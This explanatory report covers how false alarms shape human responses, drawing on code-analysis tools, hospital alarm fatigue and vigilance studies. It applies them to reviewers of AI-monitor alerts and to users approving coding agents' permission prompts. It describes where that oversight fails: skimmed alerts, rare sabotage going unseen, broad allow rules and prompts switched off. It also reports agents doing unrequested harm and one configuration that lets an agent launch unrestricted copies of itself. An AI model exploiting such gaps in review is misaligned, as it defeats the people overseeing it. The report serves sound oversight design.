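Google repeatedly found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so its main compilers don't show any. Compiler checks run during the build, the step that turns source code into a working program, so a false report stops someone's work. Before switching on a check, Google fixes every existing case of the problem in its code. Its main tool for these checks in Java is Error Prone, to which 162 authors had contributed 733 checks by January 2018.

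The 10% limit is less well supported than its wide use might suggest. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the paper's first author chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches limits at other companies. *Tricorder* (2015), an earlier paper by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, lists Coverity as a company with the same limit, but Coverity's own article gives 20%.

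### How Google switches off noisy checks

Tricorder, the platform that replaced FindBugs in code review, tracks which buttons people press on each report. It calculates a "not-useful rate" for every analyzer:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

When an analyzer's not-useful rate reaches 10%, it goes on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch it off at once, although the Tricorder team usually works with the author first. In January 2018, Tricorder was checking about 50,000 code changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. Those figures give a not-useful rate of about 3%. In a later book chapter, Google puts Tricorder's overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%.

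Clicks are a rough guide to that share. A developer who ignores a report without clicking has, by Google's definition, received an effective false positive, but the not-useful rate stays the same. Clicks also miss useful findings, because many developers fix the problem in their own editor before anyone clicks "Please fix". Sadowski and colleagues counted about 93,000 findings a day and fewer than 800 clicks on "Please fix" or "Not useful". Most of the other findings concerned unchanged lines and were hidden by default, but Google could not measure how many findings developers saw.

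The clicks were most useful for finding out what was wrong with a check. One Error Prone check warned developers when they passed too many values to a function that formats text. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was mistaken, but it was right every time. The developers had misunderstood which placeholders the function accepted. Coverity had abandoned checks that users misunderstood. The Error Prone team instead added a sentence to the message explaining the placeholders, and the complaints stopped.

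Google also learned that a lack of complaints can be misleading. Tricorder's early style checkers had personal settings that let developers hide results they disliked, so the people who could have fixed the checkers didn't hear about the problems. When Google removed the settings, developers complained immediately. The C++ checker had been running on files in another language and producing nonsense. The HTML checker was wrong so often that most people who wrote HTML had hidden its results, and Google switched it off.

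### What 20 developers complained about

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers asked about past experience with static analyzers, watched most of the participants use one, and invited them to design a better one. They then sorted the comments by subject and counted how many people had something good or bad to say about each.

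| Subject | Developers with complaints | Developers with praise |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 | 10 |
| Adjusting the tool | 17 | 3 |
| Fit with normal work | 15 | 7 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 | 7 |
| Support for teamwork | 9 | 7 |

The abstract lists false positives first among the barriers, but the study does not report how many participants complained about them. The study groups false positives under "output", with long lists and poor layout. Some participants said that false positives and large numbers of warnings would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. Nearly all complained that warnings did not explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. Most wanted the tool to suggest a fix. One developer said of how a tool fits into normal work, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it".

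The interviews don't show which of these causes mattered most, because only twenty people took part and the number who mentioned a problem doesn't measure how much it affected their decisions. All of them had used such tools, so the study leaves out developers who never tried one. The researchers also explained their goals at the start, which may have encouraged some of the complaints. Still, the list is close to what Coverity and Google found with far more users. The clearest disagreement is over settings. Seventeen developers complained that their tools were hard to adjust, but Google removed personal settings and allowed adjustments only for whole projects.

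### Facebook's Infer: the same analysis at a different time

If false alarms were the main reason developers ignored these tools, an analyzer with few of them should have done well anywhere. Facebook was able to check this with Infer, a static analyzer that looks for crashes and similar faults by following values through many functions. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the results.

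At first, Infer ran once a night over all the code for Facebook's Android app. Its team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, but the developers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned. The team then set Infer to run on each proposed code change and post its findings as review comments. Developers fixed over 70% of these, although the analysis and its estimated error rate were the same.

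If the estimate was right, at least four in five of the nightly reports were true, so most of the reports developers ignored described real bugs. The developers gave two other reasons for ignoring them. A nightly report interrupted their work and made them recall code they were not working on. It was also often irrelevant to them, because whoever had written the faulty code might have moved to other work or left the company. A comment made during code review reaches whoever wrote the change while they are still thinking about it.

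The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 20 to 30 nightly reports. But the kind of bug changed along with the timing. The nightly list covered old bugs in code already in use, while the review comments normally covered only bugs the change would introduce. Old bugs that have survived testing and use tend to matter less. Google found a similar difference when it surveyed developers about Error Prone. They considered 74% of the problems flagged during a build to be real, but only 21% of those in code that colleagues had already approved. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore have come from reporting bugs that mattered more. The colleague who has to approve the change can also see the review comments, which adds some social pressure.

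Google's attempts with FindBugs also suggest that timing is only part of the explanation. FindBugs comments appeared during code review, as Infer's did, but developers still lost confidence in them. Penix and a colleague also filed bug reports by hand, outside code review, and developers fixed about 70% of those. The two engineers had learned which kinds of warning were usually true and usually got fixed, and they concentrated on those kinds. Infer's team had looked through its nightly list too, so it isn't clear why the results were so different.

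Developers were also more tolerant of a tool they wanted. In 2016, Facebook's Android engineers were preparing to let parts of the app run at the same time, and they asked the Infer team for help finding concurrency errors. They fixed only about half of the reported errors, compared with over 70% for Infer's earlier checks. But they told the team they valued the reports, because such errors are hard to track down. In the year to March 2018, the new analysis led to more than 2,500 fixes. Coverity had dropped checks for the same kind of error because its customers couldn't follow them. Facebook's engineers, however, had a project that depended on finding these errors, and they could talk to the people who wrote the tool.

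### Security specialists and a higher tolerance for false alarms

Facebook accepted more false alarms from Zoncolan, its tool for finding security and privacy flaws. Zoncolan traces data that an attacker could control, such as the text in a web form, to sensitive parts of the code. When it can't determine which of several functions a program will call, it analyzes all of them, which produces more false alarms but misses fewer flaws. Distefano and colleagues explain that Facebook made this choice because an undetected flaw could expose users' private data.

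Facebook also controlled who saw the noisiest results. Security engineers used a dashboard that listed every alarm in the existing code. When they judged an alarm false, they told Zoncolan's developers why. Once a kind of alarm was reliable enough, Facebook began checking new code changes for it. By 2019, it was doing this for about a third of the kinds. Most of these alarms went to the security engineer on duty, who had limited time. Only the most reliable kinds went straight to the programmer as a comment. A dashboard had failed at Google, where programmers had to go out of their way to visit it, but checking alarms was part of the job for Facebook's security engineers.

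Over six months, this arrangement stopped 211 severe flaws in proposed changes and found 122 in existing code. Zoncolan accounted for 43% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers. Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have found but missed.

This evidence that specialists will keep working through a very noisy queue is weaker than it may seem. Facebook says it was willing to accept more false alarms in security, but it does not say how many false alarms its engineers read. It reports that people acted on close to 80% of Zoncolan's findings, slightly more than for Infer. The engineers could also filter the dashboard and choose what to look at.

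Some ordinary developers also seem to tolerate noise. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (2017), O'Callahan recalls learning as a graduate student that nobody would use a tool with many false positives, but now sees communities of developers who accept high false-positive rates, at least in some fields. A fixed limit such as Coverity's 30% is therefore unlikely to hold for every group of users.

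Researchers have since asked larger groups of developers about these tools. *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) combined interviews, surveys and bug records at Microsoft. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2019) began with a survey of 56 developers about how they use analyzers in different settings, such as code review. Surveys can show what annoys developers, but not whether fewer false reports would have kept them using a tool. A company could test this by randomly giving some teams a noisier version of the same analyzer, but Coverity, Google and Facebook describe no such experiment.

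### From programmers to paid safety reviewers

Most monitors of rare events cannot meet the false-alarm limits that worked for programmers. Under Google's rule for code review, the imaginary company would have to switch off almost any real monitor. Google can accept such a rule because testing and human review catch many of the remaining bugs, and it can usually fix the rest with little effort after release. A company watching for sabotage may have no other way to catch it.

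Penix and his colleague were the closest of these users to paid safety reviewers, because reading warnings was part of their job. They kept reading them for six months although more than half were false, and Google ended the arrangement because of the volume of warnings, not because the two engineers had stopped trusting the tool. This suggests that paid reviewers can tolerate more false alarms than programmers who have other work to do. But the two engineers had helped to set up the project, and they still found a real bug in almost half of the warnings. At the imaginary company, a reviewer might read 100 or more alerts for each bad session. Google did not report whether the engineers missed more real bugs as the months went by.

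Paid reviewers can't abandon the monitor, but they can read less carefully. Like Coverity's customers, they may also dismiss a correct alert because they don't understand it. Both would be harder to notice than a programmer ignoring a tool, because an unfixed bug stays in the code, where someone can find it later. When a reviewer closes an alert as harmless, the record may look the same whether they spent ten minutes or ten seconds reading the session. Measuring their accuracy wouldn't help much either, since a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would still be right 99% of the time.

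## How repeated false alarms change the way people respond

Intensive-care nurses work in conditions similar to those of the imaginary company's reviewers. Machines monitor every patient, most alarms need no response, and nurses can't abandon the system the way programmers abandoned noisy code checkers. Hospitals call the result "alarm fatigue". *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a desensitisation, with several causes, that leads staff to respond late, inadequately or not at all.

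The term covers at least four effects, which need different remedies.

| Effect | At the imaginary company | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts arrive than the reviewers can read | The number of alerts |
| Learned distrust | Reviewers have time for an alert but skim it, because the last hundred were wrong | The share of alerts that are wrong |
| Falling attention | A reviewer overlooks something in the fourth hour that they would have noticed in the first | Time spent on the task |
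| Missing rare targets | A reviewer reads carefully but still overlooks a bad session, because almost none are bad | The share of examined sessions that are bad |

Hiring more reviewers would relieve overload but not distrust. Distrust makes people try less hard, whereas people miss rare targets even when they are trying hard to find them. The two problems are easy to confuse because both get worse as precision falls.

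### The alarms in five intensive-care units

In 2010, a hospital patient in the United States died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) measured nurses' exposure to alarms. They stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013.

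The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored heart traces and, where necessary, blood pressure and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm.

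Some of the false alarms came from the monitor's software. Each patient had seven heart traces, and a weak signal in some of them could look like a stopped heart even when another trace showed a normal beat. Brushing one's teeth could produce a pattern resembling a deadly heart rhythm. Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. One patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat, whose heart rate hovered around the default limit of 130 beats a minute, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

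A single patient with weak signals produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that the nurse scientists examined, or 45%. That patient doesn't account for the main result, because even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. But the average describes few patients well, and a nurse might hear few alarms in a shift or far too many, depending on the patient.

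### False alarms and alarms that need no action

Hospital alarms, like code warnings, can be accurate and still need no response. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Alarm fatigue* (2019) reports that in a later study at the same university, none of 223 true alarms for another rhythm required action.

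In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured whether alarms at a children's hospital were valid and actionable. An alarm was valid if it correctly described the patient's condition. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
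|---|---|---|
| Alarms about a patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Valid | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

If this hospital's monitors had never raised an invalid alarm, the share of alarms that needed action would have risen to only 17% in intensive care and 2.6% on the ward. Most of the intensive-care alarms that needed no action were valid. An AI monitor can also raise a valid alert that needs no action, for example when it reports that an agent deleted a database but the user had asked for the deletion.

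Other hospitals report similar results. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36% across studies. Klopfenstein and colleagues put the share in intensive care below 23%. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Most of these short alarms probably needed no action, though duration alone can't prove it.

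These percentages also depend on who decides which alarms needed action. Bonafide and colleagues watched video and counted emergencies that staff had missed. Klopfenstein and colleagues label alarms automatically from treatment records. They count an alarm as actionable only if staff treated the patient within a set time, so an emergency that everyone ignored is recorded as needing no action. A company that calculates its monitor's precision from its reviewers' verdicts has the same problem, because the monitor will look less accurate as the reviewers become less careful.

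### Whether earlier alarms slow later responses

Hospitals had little direct evidence that needless alarms slow nurses down until a 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues. The researchers put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for 210 hours in total. They analyzed 647 potentially critical alarms that went off while no staff were in the room. For each one, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms the child's equipment had produced in the two hours before.

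| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled times, which come from a curve fitted to all the responses, rise steadily. But in the times observed on the ward, after 80 or more needless alarms, nurses still answered half of alarms as quickly as before and took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter. The model's average does not show this split between alarms that nurses answered normally and alarms they seem to have set aside.

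The study could not establish why, because it was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was. A nurse whose patient set off many alarms may simply have been busier. Nurses may also have reasoned correctly that a child who had set off 80 needless alarms that afternoon was probably fine.

Bonafide led a larger follow-up with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time the analysis accounted for many factors at once, and the earlier result did not recur. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable, which is about half the precision that the imaginary company's reviewers would face at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

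Other things made a large difference:

| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min for nurses with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min for more experienced nurses |
| An earlier alarm from the patient had needed action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none had |
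| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Nurses seem to decide when to hurry mostly by judgement. They responded faster when the type of alarm signalled a life-threatening problem, when the patient had already needed help and when no relative was there to call them. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a study by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia of its own nurses, reports that they arrived in under a minute on average when an alarm needed action. It concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. But the study included only 50 actionable alarms, so it could easily have missed an occasional disastrous delay.

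The difference between new and experienced nurses could reflect distrust of alarms that builds up over years instead of hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suspected long-term exposure matters more than recent exposure. But experienced nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait, or may be assigned different patients. A company could see the same pattern in its reviewers and be unable to tell whether they were becoming more skilled or more careless.

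Elsewhere, the number of alarms seems to matter more than how many are false. The 2016 review found only one other study that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with their response times. On a ward for adults, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no measurable difference, which suggests that overload slowed the nurses.

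Staff can keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms become more frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff acknowledged severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of one second for severe alarms and about 27 seconds for the others, calculated from the rate the study found. The researchers did not know which alarms were false, so they could not tell whether staff slowed down because they distrusted the alarms or because they had too many to handle.

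### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

Laboratory experiments can isolate distrust because the experimenter controls how often the alarm is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, so those who expected 60% to be true responded to about 60%. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

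Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when real and false alarms look the same. Someone who answers a random 60% of alarms misses about 40% of the real emergencies. If a missed emergency does much more harm than a wasted response, it is better to answer every alarm. If it doesn't, and most alarms are false, it may be better to answer none.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, nine of the imaginary company's 1,009 weekly alerts are correct. If reviewers properly read only that proportion of alerts, they would read nine a week and open a bad session about once every 12 weeks. Reading everything takes 112 alerts per bad session, or about 19 hours at ten minutes each. If finding a bad session is worth more than 19 hours of a reviewer's time, the company should want every alert read, however discouraging the work is. Reviewers who skim are responding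 sensibly to their own experience, since the work bores them and most of the risk falls on the company.

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment on how the precision of warnings affects how quickly people respond. Bonafide and colleagues cite this experiment and the one on matching as evidence that people quickly learn to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly. But participants in a laboratory have little information besides the alarm, whereas a nurse knows the patient and a reviewer can read the monitor's explanation.

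### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when it is silent. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reported an experiment that suggested the two are separate. The experiment also found that people made poor use of both valid and invalid warnings.

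If compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (trusting silence) were fully independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed events would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. An automated aid helped 32 students watch a display for faults while they kept a moving target on track on another display. When the aid tended to miss faults, students mainly stopped trusting its silence. When it tended to raise false alarms, they responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less. False alarms hurt their overall performance more than misses did.

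One half of this result applies less to AI monitoring, because the company has to rely on the monitor when it raises no alert. Nobody has time to read the 998,991 sessions it doesn't flag, however little they trust it. Like Coverity's customers, reviewers see every false alarm but rarely learn about a miss. Their experience will therefore tend to make them doubt the alerts they receive, even when the sessions they never see pose the greater danger.

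### Falling attention and rare targets

Attention can fall even when an observer has no alarm system to distrust. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and were asked to report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half hour.

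Nurses in the larger Philadelphia study also took about 15% longer to respond with each hour of their shifts, according to HealthExec. If that increase compounds, responses would take twice as long after five hours. Tiredness could explain the slowdown, but so could a growing backlog of other work or the needless alarms nurses had already heard that day.

A reviewer can keep an AI session on the screen for as long as they want to read it, whereas a radar operator watching a dial has only a moment to notice a double step. The risk is that the reviewer decides too early that they have read enough.

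In visual searches, people can be much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

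Experts at their normal work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The images and the level of expertise were the same both times, and there was no automated alarm that the radiologists could have learned to distrust.

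In the sabotage experiment described earlier, more than half of the assignments were sabotaged. If sabotage had been rare and the auditors' recognition had fallen by the same proportion as the radiologists' did, it would have gone from 55% to about 43%. Reading a long transcript is not much like searching an X-ray, so the real drop could be larger or smaller. But 55% is probably too high for a queue in which one alert in a hundred is real.

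### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Some people keep responding to alarms even when many of them are false. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem to be heading too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records of 495 such alerts to look for a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond late. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

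Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also reports no link between false alerts and aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

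This last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so they already know about the situation behind an alert and can ignore the alert when they see that it is false. A reviewer at the imaginary company knows nothing about a session until the monitor flags it, and can't safely dismiss the alert without reading the session.

The alerts were also far more precise than most AI monitors can be. 45% were false, slightly below the roughly 50% at which Axelsson estimated that people lose trust. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when only 1% of alerts are true. Warnings about aircraft flying too low, issued in the same control rooms, would have been a harder test, but Wickens and colleagues studied only conflict alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC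 environments*, estimated that 91% of the low-altitude warnings were nuisances at centres handling traffic between airports.

### Hospitals that reduced their alarms

If needless alarms make people respond poorly, removing them should help. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to do this in a 20-bed intensive-care unit. The hospital switched off ten kinds of alarm, adjusted other settings and retrained the nurses. Alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, but attitudes to alarms hardly changed among the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after.

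The project did not measure response times, so nurses may have become faster without feeling any better about the alarms. They were also still hearing the most common alarms about as often as before. Most of the reduction came from types the hospital switched off, while blood pressure alarms fell only slightly and blood oxygen alarms rose.

A simulator experiment did find better responses when there were fewer unnecessary alarms. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins while alarms went off. Half faced 18 alarms, eight of which needed action. The others faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed none. The first group dealt with 69% of its alarms. The second dealt with 87% and reported a lower workload.

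The improvement is smaller than the percentages suggest. Participants answered about 12 alarms in the noisier condition and 9 or 10 in the quieter one. The noisier group skipped between five and six alarms on average, but ten of its alarms needed no action, so those participants could have answered every important alarm and still had the lower percentage. Removing needless alarms both reduced the load and raised precision from 44% to 73%, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

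Reducing alarms by loosening their limits can harm patients. The 2016 review describes a randomised trial in which monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below 85% instead of the usual 90%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. A company that raises its AI monitor's threshold similarly gets fewer alarms but risks more harm, which it might never find out about.

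Some poor responses are unrelated to how many alarms are false. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out 40 routine tasks on the monitors they used at work. Only two of the tasks were completed by all 30 nurses, and half the nurses could not deal with a false heart-rhythm alarm. Reminders may help even if the alarms stay the same. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports response times 15% to 23% shorter among nurses who received them.

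### What higher precision would change

The experiments are good evidence that people respond less to alarms they know to be unreliable, and the mammogram study is good evidence that experts miss more when targets are rare. Hospital data don't show that recent false alarms, apart from workload and judgement, make nurses slow to reach patients in danger. No one has shown that removing needless alarms restores good responses, and Klopfenstein and colleagues still called this unknown in 2025.

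At the imaginary company, a more precise monitor would give reviewers reason to trust the alerts, and it would also make bad sessions less rare among those they read. Reviewers read only alerts, so the rate at which they encounter bad sessions is the monitor's precision, not the base rate across all million sessions. If the company cut its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, it would have 19 alerts a week, nine of them correct. Reviewers could read all 19 in little more than three hours, which would leave less time for their attention to fade.

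This works only because ten sessions a week are bad. Suppose the company is looking for deliberate sabotage, which happens once a year. Even a false positive rate of one in a million would produce 52 false alerts a year. With 90% recall, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct. One alert a week would not overload a reviewer, but most reviewers would go a year or more without seeing a real case. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 58 million harmless sessions.

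For events that rare, the company may do better to change what reviewers see. Airports add images of fictional weapons to the scans of some bags, partly to keep security staff attentive. If the company mixed five artificial bad sessions into every 100 alerts, its reviewers would regularly find something, and reading would take about 5% longer. The artificial sessions would have to closely resemble real sabotage, or reviewers could learn to spot the tests and still miss the real cases. People who approve an AI agent's commands one at a time see a similar run of harmless cases, usually without such tests.

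## Why people approve almost everything an AI agent asks to do

Many coding agents ask the user to allow or refuse certain commands before running them. These requests are called permission prompts. The user is usually the developer who set the task and wants it finished. Fixed rules normally determine when the agent must ask, so a prompt can appear even when the command doesn't look suspicious.

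To the user, a prompt for a harmless command works like a false alarm. Suppose each of the imaginary company's million weekly sessions raises ten prompts, and each of the ten bad sessions raises one for a dangerous command. Then only one prompt in a million is worth refusing. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see one about every 40 years. If reading a prompt properly takes five seconds, developers would spend about 1,400 hours reading prompts for each dangerous command. Harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, are more common than sabotage, so real prompts are worth refusing more often than this, but still rarely.

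### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Dangerous commands are rare, so a company that waits for one learns little about how closely its users pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company planted dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

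Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI classifier that allows or blocks commands in place of the user.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
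|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89.0%. If the testers had also checked everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only 6 more dangerous commands, raising the share blocked to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point in the session, which would have reduced this problem.

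Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have picked up in earlier work the habit of approving prompts. Others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

Auto mode's 89% is hard to judge without its false positive rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic does not give that rate for the experiment, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports earlier tests in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real overeager ones.

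### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without thinking. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, asked for permission before 15.8% of the agent's actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

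But a perfectly careful user would also approve almost everything. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who refuses exactly those requests approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Both figures are higher than 97%, so at that base rate most real refusals must concern harmless but unwanted commands, perhaps because the agent was taking the wrong approach. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, described below, approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI counts that as a success.

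Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users look at plans more closely. That may well be true, since a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to spend time on. But a plan is also far more likely to need changes than a command that runs a test, so users would reject more plans even if they paid equal attention to both. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because Anthropic knew which command each tester should have refused.

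Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. The agent did harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

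This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands by hand.

### How users avoid the prompts

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, compared with 13.4% for Kiro's command-line version. New Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

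Others keep the prompts but write rules that exempt certain commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it has just written, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every command.

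*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. A "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with "python", and some had switched to a mode called Full Access, in which the computer enforces no limits on the agent. One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

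Users can't block a dangerous command if no prompt appears, which lowers the overall catch rate. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no prompts, dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users block 13.6% of them in sessions with prompts. Prompts would then stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands. Broad rules reduce that share further.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt had not included enough information for the user to decide. Some reports had both problems.

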